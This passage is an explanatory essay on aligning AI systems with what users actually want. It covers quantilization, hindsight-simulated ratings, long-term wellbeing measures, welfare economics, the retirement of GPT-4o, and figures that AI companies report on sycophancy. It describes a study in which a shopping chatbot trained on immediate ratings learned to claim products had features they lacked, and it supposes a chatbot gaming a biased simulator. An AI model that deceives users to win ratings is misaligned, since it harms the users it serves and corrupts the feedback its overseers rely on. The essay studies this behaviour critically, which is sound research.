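The limit also grows quickly when harm comes from a series of choices. One conspiracy video may do a viewer no harm, while 20 in a row might change what they believe. A feed that picks each video from the top half of the options can at most double the chance of any one video, but it can make a particular series of 20 about a million times as likely. MIRI likewise warns in its announcement that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games.

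Ryan Carey's *When to use quantilization* (2019) points out that the guarantee assumes the score leaves out only harms. If ordinary actions also have large hidden benefits, a quantilizer might keep the harms and lose the benefits that offset them. If hidden harms and benefits can both be unlimited, only imitating the base distribution is safe. Carey thought the idea best suited to tasks where doing somewhat better than a person is enough, and said it needed experiments. In 2024, GreaterWrong's *Quantilization* still described it as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

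### Ratings from people who know what happened

Optimising less strongly doesn't improve the score itself. A better score could let developers safely optimise more strongly, and one way to improve ratings is to collect them after people know the outcome.

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) built a shopping chatbot to test this. A user might want a television with 8K resolution, but only the chatbot can see which of three models have it. After the conversation, the user buys one or walks away. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that lacks the required feature scores −1. Buying a suitable product scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, which is at most 1.

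When the researchers trained the chatbot on ratings given right after the conversation, it learned to claim that products had features they lacked. Ratings rose steadily during training while users' actual results fell, until users were worse off than if they had bought nothing. This is a reversal in the strict sense, although the users were simulated by another language model, Llama-3.1-70B.

Liang and colleagues addressed this by simulating what happened after the purchase and showing it to the rater before asking for a rating. They call the method reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation. A chatbot can raise a user's hopes for a television, but it can't change whether the simulated television has 8K. Ratings and true results rose together when the researchers used this method.

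They then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people. Buyers rated the service, learned whether the product met their requirement, then rated the service again and decided whether to return the product.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate rating (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating in hindsight (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True result (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
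| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have judged the two chatbots about equal, with the harmful one very slightly ahead. The better chatbot also respected its users more, because it stopped misleading them about what they would get and left them to decide what they wanted.

This is strong evidence for a narrow class of problems. The researchers gave each participant a requirement, and everyone could see afterwards whether the product met it. Advice about whether to leave a partner has no such check. The simulator can also introduce new errors. If it overrates one brand, a chatbot can raise its score by sending everyone to that brand, without saying anything untrue.

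Like other delayed ratings, hindsight ratings correct only the errors that people come to recognise.

### Asking again in real life

Collecting real users' later opinions is harder than simulating them. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a chatbot conversation, detects a related email such as a booking confirmation, and then prompts them to rate the conversation again. The extension keeps their browsing history on their computer unless they agree to share the relevant part.

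Eight people used it for two weeks. They rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. Their second rating of how far they trusted an answer was lower than the first in 32 cases and higher in 8. Their accuracy rating fell in 20 cases and rose in 3.

Relying on the chatbot, one participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy, then learned from one of them that the policy had been repealed. Another followed a recipe and found it so confusing that they needed help from YouTube, though that conversation was not among those rated twice.

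The ratings changed in the direction one would expect if first impressions are too generous, but the evidence is weak. Only the change in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not have remained significant after a standard correction for testing five ratings. More than two-thirds of the captured conversations were about homework. The repeated questions may also have made people more critical, as one participant reported.

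Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026), all at Google, go much further in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They argue that developers should consider how months of use affect people's thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of control over their lives. They cite a year-long study of cancer specialists in which AI first raised productivity and then gradually eroded expertise. A specialist in that position could keep rating the tool highly, because it becomes more useful to them as their own skill declines. Denton and colleagues do not claim that training on ratings is the only cause of such risks.

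In *Position*, Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) propose more specifically that every provider offer at least one optional mode that developers train and test for long-term wellbeing. The measures would include later regret and progress towards the user's own goals. Users could also choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge who carries out requests, a collaborator who thinks with them or a coach who challenges them. The assistant would have to give reasons when it disagreed, and the user could overrule it.

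Anderson and colleagues recognise that long-term results are sparse and noisy. To reliably detect a difference in wellbeing of 0.05 standard deviations, a company would need about 6,300 people in each of two groups. A large company could manage that for two versions of a model, but not for the millions of individual answers that need feedback during training. Long-term measures are therefore more practical for choosing which version to release than for training a model. Even then, the optimizer's curse would make the winning version look better than it is.

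### Standards that fit the assistant's role

A good teacher marks a wrong answer wrong even if the pupil would like a tick, because the job requires it and not because the teacher has predicted what the pupil would prefer on reflection. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues argue in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) that developers should hold AI systems to standards of this kind. In their view, preferences don't capture everything people value, and a system should follow norms that suit its social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that are negotiated by the people affected.

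This avoids having to work out a user's ideal preferences. An assistant can follow a rule against inventing product features without any theory of what is good for the shopper. Professional norms already combine candour with respect for choice. A doctor should tell a patient the truth about a diagnosis, but still not operate without consent.

The proposal is a philosophical argument, and no experiment shows that people fare better under it. It gained a little support in April 2025, when expert testers who asked whether GPT-4o behaved as it should noticed something that user approval had not revealed. The gap can return in two ways. Developers still need a measure of how well a model follows the norms, and a model can learn to satisfy the measure without following them. The norms may also be wrong or incomplete, especially for a role as new as an AI companion. In practice, companies have written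 most of the norms, with far less negotiation than Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call for.

### Is there a true preference underneath?

A system that sets aside a user's first reaction needs a reason to prefer some other judgement. Like Harsanyi, many behavioural economists argue that mistakes and temptation distort people's choices, and that a better procedure would reveal what they truly want.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, reject this. They say that economists picture a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and try to recover the agent's preferences by removing the faults. They see no psychological evidence that such an agent exists.

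Someone may pick cake when the cake is at the front of the counter and fruit when the fruit is there. Neither choice is necessarily a mistake, because the person may know everything relevant about both foods and reason correctly. Cake looks more appealing when it is close, and logic doesn't determine how appealing it should look. If we remove the effect of position, the person may have no preference between the two.

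Sugden's own proposal, in *The Community of Advantage* (2018), is to judge arrangements by the opportunities they give people. More options for voluntary exchange are better, whether or not a person's choices among them are consistent. The person is responsible for what they choose, and nobody else has to decide which choices reflect what they really want.

This is a serious problem for anyone who builds a system around users' "true" preferences. It applies to Kleinberg and colleagues' model of a platform. It also applies to the experiment that recommended articles people would ideally read, because nothing in its data shows that people's ideals deserve more weight than their enjoyment.

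But the argument does not apply to mistakes of fact. The shopper who asked for an 8K television and got something else did not have two equally good perspectives on the purchase. Hindsight ratings can correct that mistake whether or not people have an inner rational agent.

Opportunity is also an incomplete guide. Each TikTok user in the study by Bursztyn and colleagues had the opportunity to leave, and the average user would still have paid for everyone to leave together. A chatbot asked for advice can't just offer more options. It has to say something, and whatever it says will influence the person.

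### "As judged by themselves"

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein defended influence of this kind in *Nudge* (2008). A nudge changes how options are presented, for example which snack is at eye level, without forbidding any of them or making them much more expensive. They require that a nudge make people better off, "as judged by themselves".

In a 2018 article replying to criticism from Sugden, Sunstein distinguishes several kinds of nudge. Some help people reach an aim they already have, as a satnav does. Others help people who know they have a problem with self-control and welcome the help. In other cases, people would be content with either of two outcomes, or the nudge itself shapes what they later approve of. Sunstein accepts that the test doesn't give a unique answer in these last cases.

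Those last cases matter most for a strong optimiser. Bob came to enjoy conspiracy theories after the system showed him one. His later self would say he is better off, but his earlier self would say he is worse off. If a system can satisfy people by changing what they like, it will pass a test that only asks them afterwards. The test works much better with a fixed date, such as asking people before they start what they would count as a good result.

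Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, offer a way to judge welfare without choosing between a person's conflicting selves. They call x unambiguously better than y for a person who never picks y when x is available, whatever the framing or timing of the choice. If the person sometimes picks x and sometimes y when both are available, the method doesn't rank the two. Economists may discard a choice only if they have evidence that it shouldn't count, for example that the person misunderstood the options.

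In the Amsterdam snack example, the 75 or so people who switched between fruit and something unhealthy knew what the snacks were both times. There is no clear reason to discard either choice, so the method leaves their options unranked. A system that followed this method would give them whichever snack they asked for, but it would discard Ron's request for the wrong medicine and the shopper's purchase.

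The method is less neutral than it looks, because its rankings depend on what we count as a misunderstanding. It ranks fruit higher for about 70 of the 75 if we call hunger a distortion, but ranks the chocolate higher if we call planning a week ahead unrealistic. Still, it sensibly requires anyone who wants to set aside a person's choice to show that the person got something wrong, rather than just disapprove of the result.

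### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's model menu without notice. Many users protested. Some had built their work around the old model, and others described losing a friend. Within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote on X that suddenly withdrawing models people depended on had been a mistake.

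OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April because it flattered users. Anderson and colleagues note that users complained when the assistant was too affirming and again when it became cold. They take this as evidence that a single default personality can't suit everyone.

On Sugden's view, OpenAI took away an opportunity when it removed a product that people wanted to use and that it was able to supply. He would not ask whether their attachment to it was healthy.

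Sunstein's test gives a less certain answer here. Many of the protesters plainly judged themselves worse off, but the model may have helped create the attachment that made losing it painful. Altman raised the same worry in his post, writing that it would be bad if people felt better after talking to ChatGPT but were unknowingly nudged away from their longer-term wellbeing, "however they define it".

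Evidence about welfare can narrow the disagreement. Kirk and colleagues found in month-long trials that a warm model did the average user no measurable harm or good, which is a weak reason to take it away from people who want it. But a few users may have come to serious harm. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to his death. One lawsuit doesn't show how common such harm is, but even rare harm of this kind would be a good reason for safeguards in conversations about suicide, though a weaker reason to withdraw the model from everyone.

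In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, and said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That was probably still hundreds of thousands of people. The figure is also weak evidence of how many would have preferred the old model, because only paying users could use it, and they had to select it in place of the default. By Bernheim and Rangel's method, someone who pays for access and keeps picking GPT-4o when its successor is on the same menu has made an unusually clear choice, much clearer than that of someone who stays with the default.

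OpenAI gave two weeks' notice this time, and said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped the personality of later models and the options for adjusting their warmth. This seems better than either extreme. A company has no duty to run every old model forever. But if it decides that a style of answer is bad for people, it can tell them why, keep a range of styles available and restrict only the behaviour it has evidence against.

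### What the companies aim for

Three days before launching GPT-5, OpenAI published a statement called *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*. The company said it aimed to help people use their attention well, not to hold it, and that it cared less about how much time they spent than about whether they did what they came to do. ChatGPT would suggest breaks during long sessions. If someone asked whether to break up with their boyfriend, it should help them think the question through without giving an answer.

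The same statement says that OpenAI pays attention to whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because that shows the product is useful. But returning is a revealed preference, so it can also reflect habit or fear of missing out.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, is closer to reflective endorsement. It says that Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend who cares about us is, and that acceptable reliance is the kind "a person would endorse on reflection". It also tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions within their own lives and to avoid moralising and paternalism. It doesn't say how to find out what a particular user would endorse, so Claude has to guess, and a model trained partly on people's approval may be too ready to conclude that the user would endorse its behaviour.

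OpenAI reported in GPT-5's system card that the model's sycophancy in real conversations was 69% lower than GPT-4o's with free users and 75% lower with paying users. Anthropic said in December 2025 that its newest models scored 70–85% lower than an earlier one on tests of sycophancy and of encouraging users' delusions.

These figures are encouraging, but they cover only the part of the problem that the companies can count. They rely largely on automated judgments of what a model wrote, by standards the companies chose. Neither company appears to have published evidence that users did what they came to do, that they endorsed their reliance on the assistant months later, or that the less sycophantic models made their lives better. The studies that came closest, OpenAI's trial with MIT and Anthropic's analysis of 1.5 million conversations, were not designed to test whether either policy worked.
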